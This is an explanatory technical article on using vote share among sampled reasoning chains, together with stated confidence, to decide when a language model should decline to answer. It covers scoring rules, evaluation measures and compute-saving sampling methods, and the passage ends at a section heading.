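# Agreement among sampled reasoning chains as a signal for when a model should decline to answer

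## Sampled reasoning chains, vote share and the decision to decline

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from a probability distribution over what could come next. Two runs on the same question can therefore end in different answers. The number of runs that end in the same answer is a rough measure of confidence, and anyone who can query the model can compute it without an answer key or access to the model's internals. A system can use that count to decide whether to give the answer or abstain, for example by saying "I don't know".

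Much of the current interest is in reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before their final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes such training. DeepSeek gave a base model problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check. It rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in separate tags, but did not constrain the content of the reasoning. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, came to write hundreds to thousands of tokens of reasoning per problem. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training run.

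### Chains, final answers and the vote share

A chain is one run of a model on a question. It consists of the reasoning text and one final answer. Only the final answer is counted, so two chains that reach 42 by different methods agree, while an error in the last line can make two chains disagree even if their reasoning is almost identical.

A program has to find the final answer in each chain and decide when two answers are the same. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced voting over chains in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. On arithmetic problems, they took the first number after the words "The answer is". DeepSeek required the model to put mathematical answers in a fixed format, such as a box. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) normalised the answers, then compared them as numbers on mathematics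 problems and as option letters on multiple-choice ones.

How answers are parsed affects the result, because a parsing error looks like disagreement. Before Althoubi removed responses that matched none of the offered options, one model appeared to give 20 different answers on a benchmark with four options. Free-text answers are even harder to compare, because a program must judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. For that reason, Wang and colleagues restricted their method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers. Most of the later experiments on reasoning models also use numbers or option letters.

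The majority answer is the final answer that occurs most often among the chains, even if fewer than half of them end in it. With K chains, the vote share is

vote share = (number of chains that end in the majority answer) / K.

*Mirror-Consistency* (2024) calls vote share the most common way to turn repeated samples into a confidence score. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for reasoning models and breaks ties between leading answers at random.

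### From voting to confidence

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted higher accuracy, and abstention was a side issue. The usual practice in 2022 was to show a model a few worked examples and have it write a single chain, taking the most probable token at every step. Their method, self-consistency, keeps the worked examples but samples many chains at random and returns the most common answer. With 40 chains, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also tried weighting each chain by the probability the model gave its text, adjusted for length. That scored 74.1%, so the weighting did not improve on a plain count.

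Unlike today's reasoning models, the models in that paper wrote a few sentences of working because the prompt showed them how. Voting still helps models that reason at length. It raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the AIME problems from 77.9% to 86.7%.

Wang and colleagues reported that the share of chains agreeing with the majority answer correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, found that repetition among sampled outputs was a more reliable guide to when to abstain than the model's likelihood for its answer or its own check of that answer. Lyu et al. (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, compared eleven models on nine reasoning datasets and found that scores based on consistency matched observed accuracy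 better than existing methods that adjust a model's confidence afterwards. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of errors in financial question answering, calls agreement among samples a well-established measure of confidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, notes that systems now also use agreement to decide which questions to pass to another model and how many samples to draw for each.

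All of these uses assume that correct reasoning processes, even when they differ, tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do. Wang and colleagues stated this as a hypothesis. The rationale is that a problem with a single right answer can usually be solved in several ways, while mistakes can happen at many points and lead to many different wrong answers.

The second half of that assumption matters as much as the first. If wrong chains make the same mistake, a wrong answer gets a high vote share, and we can't tell it from a right one by the count alone. Althoubi found that a model's wrong answers coincide more often when it reasons at length than when it does not.

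### A worked count

Suppose that of eight chains sampled for one question, five end in 42 and the other three end in 40, 44 and 45. The majority answer is 42, and its vote share is 5/8 = 0.625.

The vote share ignores how the other three chains are distributed. Entropy takes them into account. It is the sum of −q ln q over the different answers, where q is the fraction of chains that give each answer, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Here it comes to

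−0.625 ln 0.625 − 3 × 0.125 ln 0.125 ≈ 0.29 + 0.78 ≈ 1.07 nats.

Entropy is 0 when all eight chains agree and ln 8, about 2.08, when they all give different answers. If the three chains that didn't produce 42 had all produced 44, the vote share would still be 0.625, but the entropy would fall to about 0.66. Lower entropy is usually treated as higher confidence, although three chains agreeing on one alternative to 42 is arguably a worse sign than three chains giving different alternatives.

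Eight chains are also a small sample. The standard error of a proportion q from K independent draws is √(q(1 − q)/K), which here is √(0.625 × 0.375/8) ≈ 0.17. Another eight chains from the same model could easily give 42 four or six times. Sampling more chains gives a more precise estimate of how often the model answers 42, but doesn't establish whether 42 is right.

The vote share must therefore be distinguished from the success rate, which is the fraction of chains whose final answer is correct. If 42 has a vote share of 0.625 and is the right answer, the success rate is also 0.625. If the right answer is 44, the success rate falls to 0.125 while the vote share stays at 0.625. Telling the two cases apart requires the answer key.

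### When declining pays

How confident a system should be before it answers depends on what a mistake costs. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for pattern-recognition systems that may reject an input, and the same reasoning applies to a language model. Let a right answer score 1, a wrong answer −λ and a refusal 0. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected score from giving it is

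p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ.

Answering beats declining when this is above zero, so the rule is to answer only when

p > λ/(1 + λ).

When λ = 1, the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, and the threshold is 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.8 when λ = 4. When λ = 0, there is no penalty for a wrong answer, so guessing is never worse than declining.

Papers express the same rule using different scoring conventions. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, set the threshold τ first and derive the scores from it. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, give zero reward for wrong answers and a positive reward for abstaining, which is equal to the threshold. The table shows each convention at a threshold of 0.8.

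| Convention | Right answer | Wrong answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty λ = 4 | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| Terven and colleagues, τ = 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Davidov and colleagues, abstention reward 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Some experiments put the rule into the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reuses an instruction by Kalai and colleagues that tells the model to answer only above 75% confidence, with 1 point for a right answer, 3 points off for a mistake and none for "I don't know". The penalty matches the threshold, since 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75. The original preprint gave a penalty of 2, which would put the threshold at about 0.67.

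The rule can be applied to the eight chains by using the vote share as p. With λ = 1, the expected score is 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25, so the system answers 42. With λ = 4, it is 0.625 − 1.5 = −0.875, so the system declines. At that penalty it would need seven matching chains out of eight, because six give a vote share of only 0.75, below the threshold of 0.8. Even the decision to answer at λ = 1 is uncertain, because 0.625 is less than one standard error above the threshold of 0.5.

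Using vote share as p in Chow's rule also assumes that answers with a vote share of 0.625 are right 62.5% of the time. This is a large assumption, because p is the probability that the answer is right, while a vote share estimates the probability that the model will produce the same answer again. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove their results on optimal rejection for the case where the underlying probabilities are known.

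The vote share is probably not a reliable estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. Ding points out that on a four-option question it cannot fall much below 1/4, even if the model answers at random. The problem is worse with few chains. If a model picks uniformly among four options and runs eight times, the option that happens to get the most votes will have an average share of about 0.44, but it will be right only a quarter of the time. Ding, like Del and colleagues, therefore uses the vote share to rank answers and does not read it as a probability.

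### Measuring how well a decline rule works

Four measures recur in the experiments. To see how they differ, suppose a model answers ten questions, sampling eight chains for each.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Majority answer right? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |

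Coverage is the fraction of questions that the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those questions. If the model answers all ten questions, coverage is 1 and selective risk is 0.4. If it answers only when the vote share is above 0.5, it answers seven questions and gets two wrong, so coverage is 0.7 and selective risk is about 0.29. If it answers only when the vote share is above 0.8, it answers four and gets one wrong, so coverage is 0.4 and selective risk is 0.25.

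Selective risk and coverage need to be read together, since a system can reach a very low selective risk by answering almost nothing. Ding therefore plots selective risk against coverage, adding questions in order of decreasing vote share. Franc and colleagues show that the best strategy is to decline when the expected error exceeds a threshold, whether the aim is the lowest total loss, the highest coverage at a given risk or the lowest risk at a given coverage.

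For a fixed score, a stricter threshold usually lowers both risk and coverage. A better score can lower risk while raising coverage. Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to check the answers that Qwen3-14B, an open model, gave to trivia questions from TriviaQA. Compared with a filter based on the model's own assessment of its answers, the component raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. The model gave short answers with its extended reasoning turned off, and neither score came from a vote, so the result illustrates the measures but is not evidence about sampled reasoning chains.

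AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates the score without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Of the ten answers, six are right and four are wrong, which makes 24 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher vote share in 17 pairs and ties in two, so the AUROC is (17 + 2 × 0.5)/24 = 0.75. An uninformative score would get 0.5.

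Calibration is how closely the score matches the observed frequency of correct answers. The four questions with a vote share above 0.8 have an average vote share of about 0.94, but only three of the four answers are right. Four questions are too few to draw conclusions about a real model, but a similar gap over thousands of questions would mean overconfidence.

A score can do well on AUROC and badly on calibration, or the reverse. Halving every vote share in the table would change the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.75, because the order stays the same. Giving every question a score of 0.6 would match the overall accuracy exactly but produce an AUROC of 0.5.

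Chow's rule needs calibrated scores as well as a good ranking. At λ = 4, the rule is to answer when the vote share is above 0.8, which earns three points and loses four on these ten questions. Declining every question would have scored better. Answering only the two unanimous questions would have earned two points, so the ranking was useful but the cutoff was too low. Correcting a cutoff requires questions with known answers. Terven and colleagues used 500 of them to convert raw scores into probabilities, and other methods use such questions to choose a cutoff with a finite-sample guarantee on errors.

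### Questions with no answer and questions the model cannot answer

One reason for a model to decline is that the question has a correct answer the model does not reliably find, as with a hard competition problem or an obscure date. Another is that the question has no single right answer because it leaves out necessary information, rests on a false premise or allows several readings.

A bare "I don't know" is more appropriate when the model cannot recall a fact than when nobody could answer the question as written. Under the grading criteria in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions that call for abstention, a model may ask for clarification when a question is underspecified. If the question is ambiguous, the model may also answer each possible reading.

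Vote share rests on the assumption that correct chains converge on the right answer, which requires the question to have one. If the question is "Pens cost £2 each. How much did Ana spend?", every chain might assume that Ana bought one pen and answer £2. The vote share would then be 1, even though the question has no right answer. Agreement can still be useful on such questions. Cole and colleagues built their test around ambiguous questions and found that sampling-based scores brought larger improvements on these than on relatively clear ones, presumably because different samples settled on different readings. The vote share therefore helps detect a gap in a question only if the chains fill it in different ways.

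Success rates have the same limit, because calculating them requires a correct answer to compare with. The TriviaQA questions that Terven and colleagues used all have reference answers, so when a model declines one, an answer exists but the model could not be trusted to produce it.

### The GRPO training step

A threshold on the vote share leaves the model unchanged. The other route is to train the model to decline by itself, and then it matters how training compares chains. DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Each step samples a group of chains on the same question, 64 in DeepSeekMath and 16 in DeepSeek-R1, and scores each chain. A chain's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes the tokens of chains with a positive advantage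 more likely and those of chains with a negative advantage less likely, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once. Suppose five of eight chains are right and score 1 while the other three score 0. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each right chain gets an advantage of about 0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. If seven are right, the standard deviation drops to about 0.33 and the one wrong chain gets about −2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions on which correctness varies little, and notes a 2025 proposal to drop the division. If all eight chains score the same, the standard deviation is zero. *OR Else* (2026) includes a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. Every advantage is then zero, so the scores on that question don't change the model.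 With scores of 1 and 0, the group mean is the success rate, so this form of training needs an answer key, unlike the vote share.

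## How many chains are needed, and what they cost compared with short answers

A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, so every extra chain takes a lot of computation. To measure how much extra chains help, Del and colleagues ran three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions and compared vote share with stated confidence, the model's own numerical rating of how sure it is. On average, two chains scored on both signals separated right answers from wrong ones better than eight chains scored on either signal alone.

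### From two chains to eight

The three models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (set to high reasoning effort), Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, and DeepSeek-R1-8B (a small Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on chains from R1). Three of the question sets cover mathematics: GSM8K, 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, and the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Eight sets cover science and technical subjects (STEM), including GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. The last six sets are labelled humanities, although they include law, business and psychology. Chains could be up to 60,000 tokens long.

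Del and colleagues sampled ten chains per question. To estimate the results with K chains, they drew K of the ten at random, computed the scores and the AUROC, and averaged over many draws. This uses the stored chains efficiently, but it makes the reported margins too narrow, because any two draws of eight from the same ten chains share at least six, and every draw uses the same questions.

Each prompt asked the model to end with its answer and a confidence from 1 to 100. The experiment compared vote share with two other scores:

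averaged stated confidence = mean of the stated confidences, divided by 100, over the chains that end in the majority answer

mixed score = 0.5 × vote share + 0.5 × averaged stated confidence

In the earlier example, five of eight chains ended in 42. If their stated confidences were 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 70%, the average is 0.84 and the mixed score is 0.5 × 0.625 + 0.5 × 0.84 ≈ 0.73. The confidence of the other three chains doesn't affect the score.

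The table gives the AUROC for each domain, averaged over models and question sets. It is in percent, so chance is 50.

| Score | Chains | Mathematics | STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 68.5 |
| Stated confidence | 2 | 73.4 | 75.8 | 70.4 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 81.4 | 78.3 | 72.6 |
| Vote share | 2 | 70.6 | 66.6 | 63.3 |
| Vote share | 5 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 69.3 |
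| Vote share | 8 | 79.4 | 75.5 | 71.3 |
| Mixed score | 2 | 84.2 | 80.2 | 74.9 |
| Mixed score | 8 | 88.4 | 82.0 | 77.0 |

Vote share's AUROC starts low because two chains can only agree or disagree. The AUROC is then 50 plus half the gap, in percentage points, between the chains' agreement rates on right and wrong answers. An AUROC of 70.6 means a gap of about 41 points. If the pairs agreed on 95% of the questions they got right, they would also agree on about 54% of those they got wrong. In the humanities the gap is only about 27 points.

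More chains help, but with diminishing returns. In STEM, going from two chains to five adds 6.6 points to the AUROC of vote share, and going from five to eight adds 2.3. Accuracy rises much less between one chain and eight, from 89.6% to 91.9% in mathematics, from 79.1% to 81.0% in STEM and from 65.9% to 67.7% in the humanities. On these questions, then, the extra chains mainly help identify which answers to trust.

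### Where agreement beats stated confidence

Averaged within each domain, vote share from eight chains has a lower AUROC than stated confidence from eight chains. The AIME problems are the clearest exception. On these, vote share from two chains has an AUROC of 82.6, compared with 66.4 for a single stated confidence. With eight chains, vote share reaches 90.0 and stated confidence 81.7.

This exception is based on few errors. With eight chains, gpt-oss-20b gets 98.2% of the AIME problems right, or about one wrong answer in 60, so its AUROC on that set depends on where a single mistake falls in the ranking. DeepSeek-R1-8B gets about 15 wrong, and its stated confidence has a higher AUROC than its vote share, at 95.2 against 89.7. The result also depends partly on how the model is asked for its confidence, since Del and colleagues found that a simpler request substantially raised the AUROC of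 stated confidence on AIME.

The 60 AIME problems count as much toward the mathematics average as each of the other two question sets, which have more than 1,300 questions each. Without AIME, vote share from eight chains would average about 74 in mathematics, slightly below its STEM average, so mathematics leads STEM on agreement alone only because of AIME. The mixed score would still be higher in mathematics without AIME, at about 86 against 82 in STEM.

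Law is a more reliable exception because it has 1,101 questions. Vote share from eight chains scores 66.8 in law, compared with 59.4 for stated confidence. The models answer about half of the law questions correctly, and their stated confidence is a poor guide to which ones. Vote share from eight chains is also very slightly ahead in physics and engineering.

By contrast, vote share is a weak signal of error for Qwen3-30B-A3B on GSM8K, and sampling more chains barely helps. The model gets nearly 96% of the questions right, but vote share has an AUROC of only 57.0 with two chains and 59.7 with eight, so the chains agree almost as often when the model is wrong as when it is right.

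### Why two chains and a stated confidence go a long way

The mixed score from two chains beats both vote share alone and stated confidence alone from eight chains in all three domain averages. The only exceptions among the 17 question sets are law and AIME, where vote share from eight chains does better, and GPQA Diamond, where stated confidence from eight chains is ahead by half a point.

The arithmetic explains much of this. When two chains agree, the mixed score is 0.5 plus half their average stated confidence. When they disagree, it is 0.25 plus half the stated confidence of the answer chosen by random tie-break. A question with disagreement can outrank one with agreement only if its stated confidence is more than 0.5 higher, and a model's stated confidence seldom varies that much between questions. So the score mostly ranks questions with agreement first and uses stated confidence to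 order the questions within each group. With two chains, vote share alone can't order the questions within a group.

Del and colleagues varied the weight on vote share from 0 to 1 and found nearly the same AUROC everywhere except at the two ends, where only one signal is used. The two signals ranked the questions least similarly with few chains and in mathematics, which is where combining them helped most. The rankings became more similar as the researchers added chains.

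More elaborate ways of getting a confidence score helped little. The team tried six methods, three of which ran the model a second time to read the finished chain and judge it. In mathematics, the best of these three reached an AUROC of 73.8, compared with 73.2 for simply asking for a confidence number along with the answer. Judging a chain takes another pass by a reasoning model, and that compute is better used to sample a second chain.

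All of these figures measure ranking. Del and colleagues set no threshold and reported neither coverage nor selective risk, so their results show which score a decline rule should use, but not how many errors would remain after applying it.

### Eight chains against eight short answers

The other way to get more votes is to shorten each chain. Del and colleagues compared gpt-oss-20b at its high and low reasoning settings on mathematics, physics and psychology questions, allowing the same number of tokens at each setting. Vote share was a much weaker signal at the high setting. Stated confidence remained a strong signal there and improved reliably with more samples.

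Part of the reason is that the low setting gets many more votes for the same number of tokens. Del and colleagues also point out that a model can try and discard several candidate answers within a long chain before it settles on one. Some of the doubt that would show up as disagreement between short answers is therefore missing from the final answers of long chains. Althoubi's comparison of the same model with reasoning on and off suggests that long reasoning also makes wrong answers coincide more often. If so, agreement becomes less informative however many chains are sampled.

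This comparison covers one model on three subjects. The model still writes some reasoning at its low setting, so the comparison is between long chains and short ones. Strict single-answer sampling, with no reasoning before the answer, is a more extreme case than the low setting.

Figures from two papers allow a rough comparison of token use. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the total tokens used in very large votes by several reasoning models. Dividing those totals by the number of chains gives about 9,800 tokens per chain for DeepSeek-R1-8B on GPQA Diamond, and about 40,800 for gpt-oss-20b at high effort on the 2025 AIME. For short answers, the compute figures in *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) imply roughly 330 tokens per answer on GPQA Diamond for Qwen-2.5-7B, which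 is similar in size to DeepSeek-R1-8B and writes a little working before it answers.

| On GPQA Diamond | Long chains (DeepSeek-R1-8B) | Short answers (Qwen-2.5-7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per sample | about 9,800 | about 330 |
| Tokens for eight samples | about 78,000 | about 2,600 |
| Accuracy of one sample | 62.8% | 27.9% |
| Accuracy of the largest vote | 72.5% (512 chains) | 36.6% (16 answers) |

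Eight long chains use about as many tokens as 240 short answers. For a vote share near 0.6, the standard error is about 0.17 with eight votes and about 0.03 with 240, so the short answers give a far more precise estimate of the share. For gpt-oss-20b on the AIME, eight chains use about 326,000 tokens per problem. The chains can run in parallel, so adding chains increases the waiting time much less than the token count.

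The short answers are much less accurate, though. On GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options, a single short answer from Qwen-2.5-7B does little better than a guess, and a vote among 16 is still far less accurate than one long chain from DeepSeek-R1-8B. Part of that gap comes from DeepSeek-R1-8B's newer base model. The figures also vary with the set-up, and Del and colleagues measured 58.7% for one chain from the same model. But the gap is too wide for either factor to explain all of it.

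Low accuracy limits coverage, the share of questions a system can answer rather than decline. Even if vote share ranked every right short answer above every wrong one, a system could answer only 36.6% of the questions without error. It would have to decline the rest, including many that a single long chain gets right. A high AUROC on short answers shows only that vote share separates the right short answers from the wrong ones.

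A system also can't simply take its answer from a long chain and its confidence from a vote among short ones. The vote measures how much the short chains agree on their answer, but on a hard question the long chain often reaches a different one. If the two answers match, that is some evidence that the answer is correct, but the experiments here don't measure how much.

For DeepSeek-R1-8B on GPQA Diamond, the mixed score from the two-chain recipe has an AUROC of 81.6 and takes about 20,000 tokens. Vote share from eight chains has an AUROC of 74.7 and takes about 78,000. Stating a confidence adds only a line to each chain.

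### Stopping when the vote has a clear leader

Many questions don't need the full number of chains. If the first four all end in 42, the next four will rarely change the result. Adaptive sampling therefore checks the votes after each chain and stops once one answer is far enough ahead.

Kim and colleagues build on a rule of this kind called Adaptive Consistency. It estimates the probability that the leading answer, with v₁ votes, would stay ahead of the second, with v₂ votes, if sampling continued. The leader's long-run share of the votes for these two answers is an unknown number p. The rule assumes that all values of p are equally likely before any votes are counted, so p has a Beta distribution with parameters v₁ + 1 and v₂ + 1 after the votes are counted. Sampling stops when the probability that p exceeds 1/2 reaches 0.95.

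When all the chains agree, that probability is 1 − (1/2)^(v₁ + 1). It is about 0.94 after three chains and 0.97 after four, so sampling stops at four. If one chain disagrees, stopping requires six votes against one, or seven chains in all. In the earlier example, with five votes for 42 and one each for 40, 44 and 45, the probability is 0.94, so sampling would continue.

Kim and colleagues made two changes to save more computation. Both use a confidence score based on how concentrated the model's probabilities for the next token are at each step. They average this score over sliding windows of text and keep only the lowest-scoring tenth, on the theory that one uncertain passage can spoil an answer. The first change is to accept a single response if its score clears a threshold. They set the threshold using 128 questions with known answers or, where there are none, the spread of scores on the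 test questions.

If the response fails that test, sampling begins. The second change gives confident responses more weight. A response whose score is z standard deviations above average adds exp(0.7z) votes, with a minimum of one. A response one standard deviation above average counts for about two votes, so two such responses with the same answer are enough to stop sampling.

On GSM8K with Google's Gemma-3-4B, the full method used 71% less compute than a fixed vote of 16 chains, with almost the same accuracy (92.0% against 92.1%). Plain Adaptive Consistency saved 62%, so most of the gain came from counting votes. The savings were smaller on harder questions. On Omni-Math, a set of olympiad problems, the same model saved 31% with the full method and 27% with the plain one. Kim and colleagues tested five models, all of which write fairly short solutions, and did not test models that reason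 at length.

They also measured only accuracy and compute. Using the same rule to decide when to decline is a problem because it stops sampling as soon as the votes agree strongly enough. Suppose a model gives 42 on 70% of its chains. The probability that the first four all end in 42 is 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24, so a rule that stops when the first four chains agree would report a vote share of 1 about a quarter of the time, even though the long-run share is 0.7. A decline threshold chosen for eight or 16 chains therefore doesn't carry over to votes that stopped early. The Martingale Majority Certificate, one of the decline rules with a stated error rate, is a stopping rule designed to stay valid when the votes are checked repeatedly.

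A system that may decline can also stop early when no answer can still reach its threshold. If it allows 16 chains and answers only when the vote share is above 0.8, it needs 13 matching chains. Once four chains have ended in something other than the leading answer, no answer can reach 13, so the system can decline without sampling more. Under the rule of Kim and colleagues, it would keep sampling to find a winner. That probably wastes the most compute on the hardest questions, where declining is most likely.

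One of their measurements comes close to a test of abstention, because the first step works like a decline rule, accepting some responses and passing on the rest. On GSM8K, it accepted 60.6% of Gemma-3-27B's responses, and 98.6% of those were right, which gives a selective risk of 1.4% at a coverage of 0.61. Llama-3.2-3B did much worse on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Only 7.2% of its responses were accepted, and about 14% of those were wrong.

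### Cutting off weak chains

Adaptive sampling reduces the number of chains generated. DeepConf, the method of Fu and colleagues, can also cut individual chains short. It computes a confidence score for each token from the probabilities of the 20 most likely candidates, then averages the scores over a moving window of 2,048 tokens. If the average drops below a threshold, the chain stops and is left out of the vote.

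DeepConf sets a separate threshold for each question. It first runs 16 chains to the end and records the lowest window average in each. Its strict setting puts the threshold where only the top 10% of those chains would have survived, and its cautious setting puts it where 90% would have. DeepConf then samples more chains, stopping any whose window average falls below the threshold, and weights each vote by the chain's confidence. Sampling ends when the leading answer has 95% of the weighted vote or the budget runs out.

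With a budget of 512 chains, the strict setting cut the tokens that gpt-oss-120b used on the 2025 AIME by 84.7%, and accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%. DeepSeek-R1-8B used 69.0% fewer tokens on the same problems, and its accuracy rose from 82.3% to 86.4%. Qwen3-8B used 52.7% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 82.5% to 78.1%. The cautious setting saved between 17% and 59% of tokens and left accuracy about the same. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to questions on which the most confident chains share a wrong answer.

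These savings are on budgets far larger than most decline rules would use. Since the first 16 chains always run to the end, a system that samples only eight would have to double that number to use the method. With a limit of 32 chains, Qwen3-32B used about 8.9 million tokens on the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME in the strict setting. At its average chain length, 32 full chains per problem would take about 12.5 million tokens, so the saving is under 30%.

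DeepConf's tests, like those of adaptive sampling, measured accuracy and token use but not abstention. Filtering also changes what the vote share means. If DeepConf cuts off the chains that would have ended in other answers, the remaining chains will agree more than the model's chains do in general. That helps in choosing an answer, but it removes some of the disagreement that would have led the system to decline.

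*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) reports that, on the chains it examines, much of the benefit of filtering by token confidence comes from length, because a reasoning model's shorter chains are more often correct and the filter tends to favour them. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) compares DeepConf with another way of weighting chains, at equal token budgets on gpt-oss-20b. On problems from the February 2026 round of HMMT, a student competition, the DeepConf variants scored between 76% and 77% at the largest budget, and the other method scored 78.2%. The difference is small, but it suggests that token confidence is not the best available weight.

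### Predicting from one chain whether more are needed

In *Learning When to Sample*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the first chain to decide whether to sample more. The model writes one complete chain on a multiple-choice question. For each sentence, the method records 32 numbers, which cover the probability of each option if the model had to answer at that point, the model's uncertainty over its next tokens, the length so far, and simple features of the wording, such as the number of hedging words. A small neural network uses the whole sequence to estimate the probability that the final answer is right. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the system gives that answer. Otherwise it samples more chains, up to ten, and stops when they agree sufficiently.

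The network was trained only on MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, and tested on that set and three others. The method used 71.7% fewer tokens than voting over ten chains, and its accuracy was 0.41 percentage points lower. Compared with a vote that already stopped early, it used 36.6% fewer tokens and lost 0.31 points.

The chains in these tests were short. For gpt-oss-20b, the whole procedure, including the extra chains, averaged between about 540 and 1,070 tokens per question, a small fraction of one long chain on GPQA Diamond. Longer chains would give the network more sentences to judge from, but the network would also have to learn from text full of false starts and corrections. It is not yet known whether the same savings would hold for longer chains.

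Xiong and colleagues did not test abstention either, although their network already estimates from a single chain the probability that the answer is right, which is what a decline rule needs. Using 500 questions with known answers from each set, they picked the threshold for gpt-oss-20b that saved the most tokens while keeping accuracy within half a point of the best. It was 0.20 for mathematics word problems and 0.80 for MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, so a decline rule would probably also need its own threshold for each subject. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

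### Declining before a chain is finished

The last way to reduce computation is to stop partway through a single chain and decline to answer. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, designed this method for ill-posed questions, such as a word problem with a number missing. Reasoning models often write that something is missing, then answer anyway.

Their method counts phrases that suggest a problem is unanswerable, such as "impossible to determine". To find these phrases, the team took 400 problems from GSM8K, made an unanswerable version of each by removing information, and looked for wording that distinguished the reasoning chains for the two versions. They found 102 expressions. During a new chain, a program checks the count every 250 tokens and stops the chain if the count is too high. The system can then say "I don't know" or ask for the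 missing information. The program needs only the text of the reasoning, so it also works with a commercial model whose provider shows the chain.

Xie and colleagues give two definitions of too many phrases. The first compares the count with the usual rate. If the phrases normally come μ tokens apart on average, with standard deviation σ, the expected count after t tokens is t/μ and its standard deviation is approximately √(tσ²/μ³). If μ and σ are both 500, the expected count after 2,000 tokens is four, with a standard deviation of about two. A count of ten is three standard deviations too high. A rule that allows 5% false alarms over 20 checks stops a chain at about 2.8 standard deviations, so it would stop this one.

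The second definition makes no assumption about how the phrases are spaced. It is based on the highest density of phrases that each chain reaches at any check, measured on ordinary, answerable questions. With 99 such chains and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest of the 99 values. A new chain on an answerable question then has at most a 5% chance of crossing it, provided the new question comes from the same source as the other 99. Setting the threshold doesn't require collecting ill-posed questions, which is useful because users can leave out information in too many ways to cover.

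Unlike the methods described so far, this one was built and tested for cases where the model should not answer. Xie and colleagues ran it on 12 reasoning models and measured how often it halted on answerable and on ill-posed questions, and how many tokens it saved on the ill-posed ones. They chose different kinds of questions for setting the thresholds than for testing, and they report the largest gains in mathematics. The method could catch a question like the earlier one about Ana's pens, which vote share can miss. It helps less when the model gets a well-posed question wrong without any sign of doubt.

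Davidov and colleagues address that second kind of question in *Knowing When to Quit*. They apply the comparison behind Chow's rule at every point in the chain. The model stops and declines once its estimated chance of reaching a right answer falls below the reward for abstaining. With an abstention reward of 0.3, a chain with an estimated chance of 0.6 would continue, but it would stop if the estimate later dropped to 0.2. They tested the rule by measuring the accuracy of the answers that remained after abstention. Its success depends on how accurately a separate estimator can predict whether an unfinished chain will reach a right answer. Training the model to refuse by itself would be a substitute that uses less compute per question, because it takes one chain and no estimator.

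## One model with reasoning switched on and off

To test whether long reasoning itself makes wrong answers more alike, Althoubi compared Alibaba's Qwen3 models with themselves, with extended reasoning switched on and off. Both modes use the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two usually also differ in size, training data and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens).

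### The same weights in two modes

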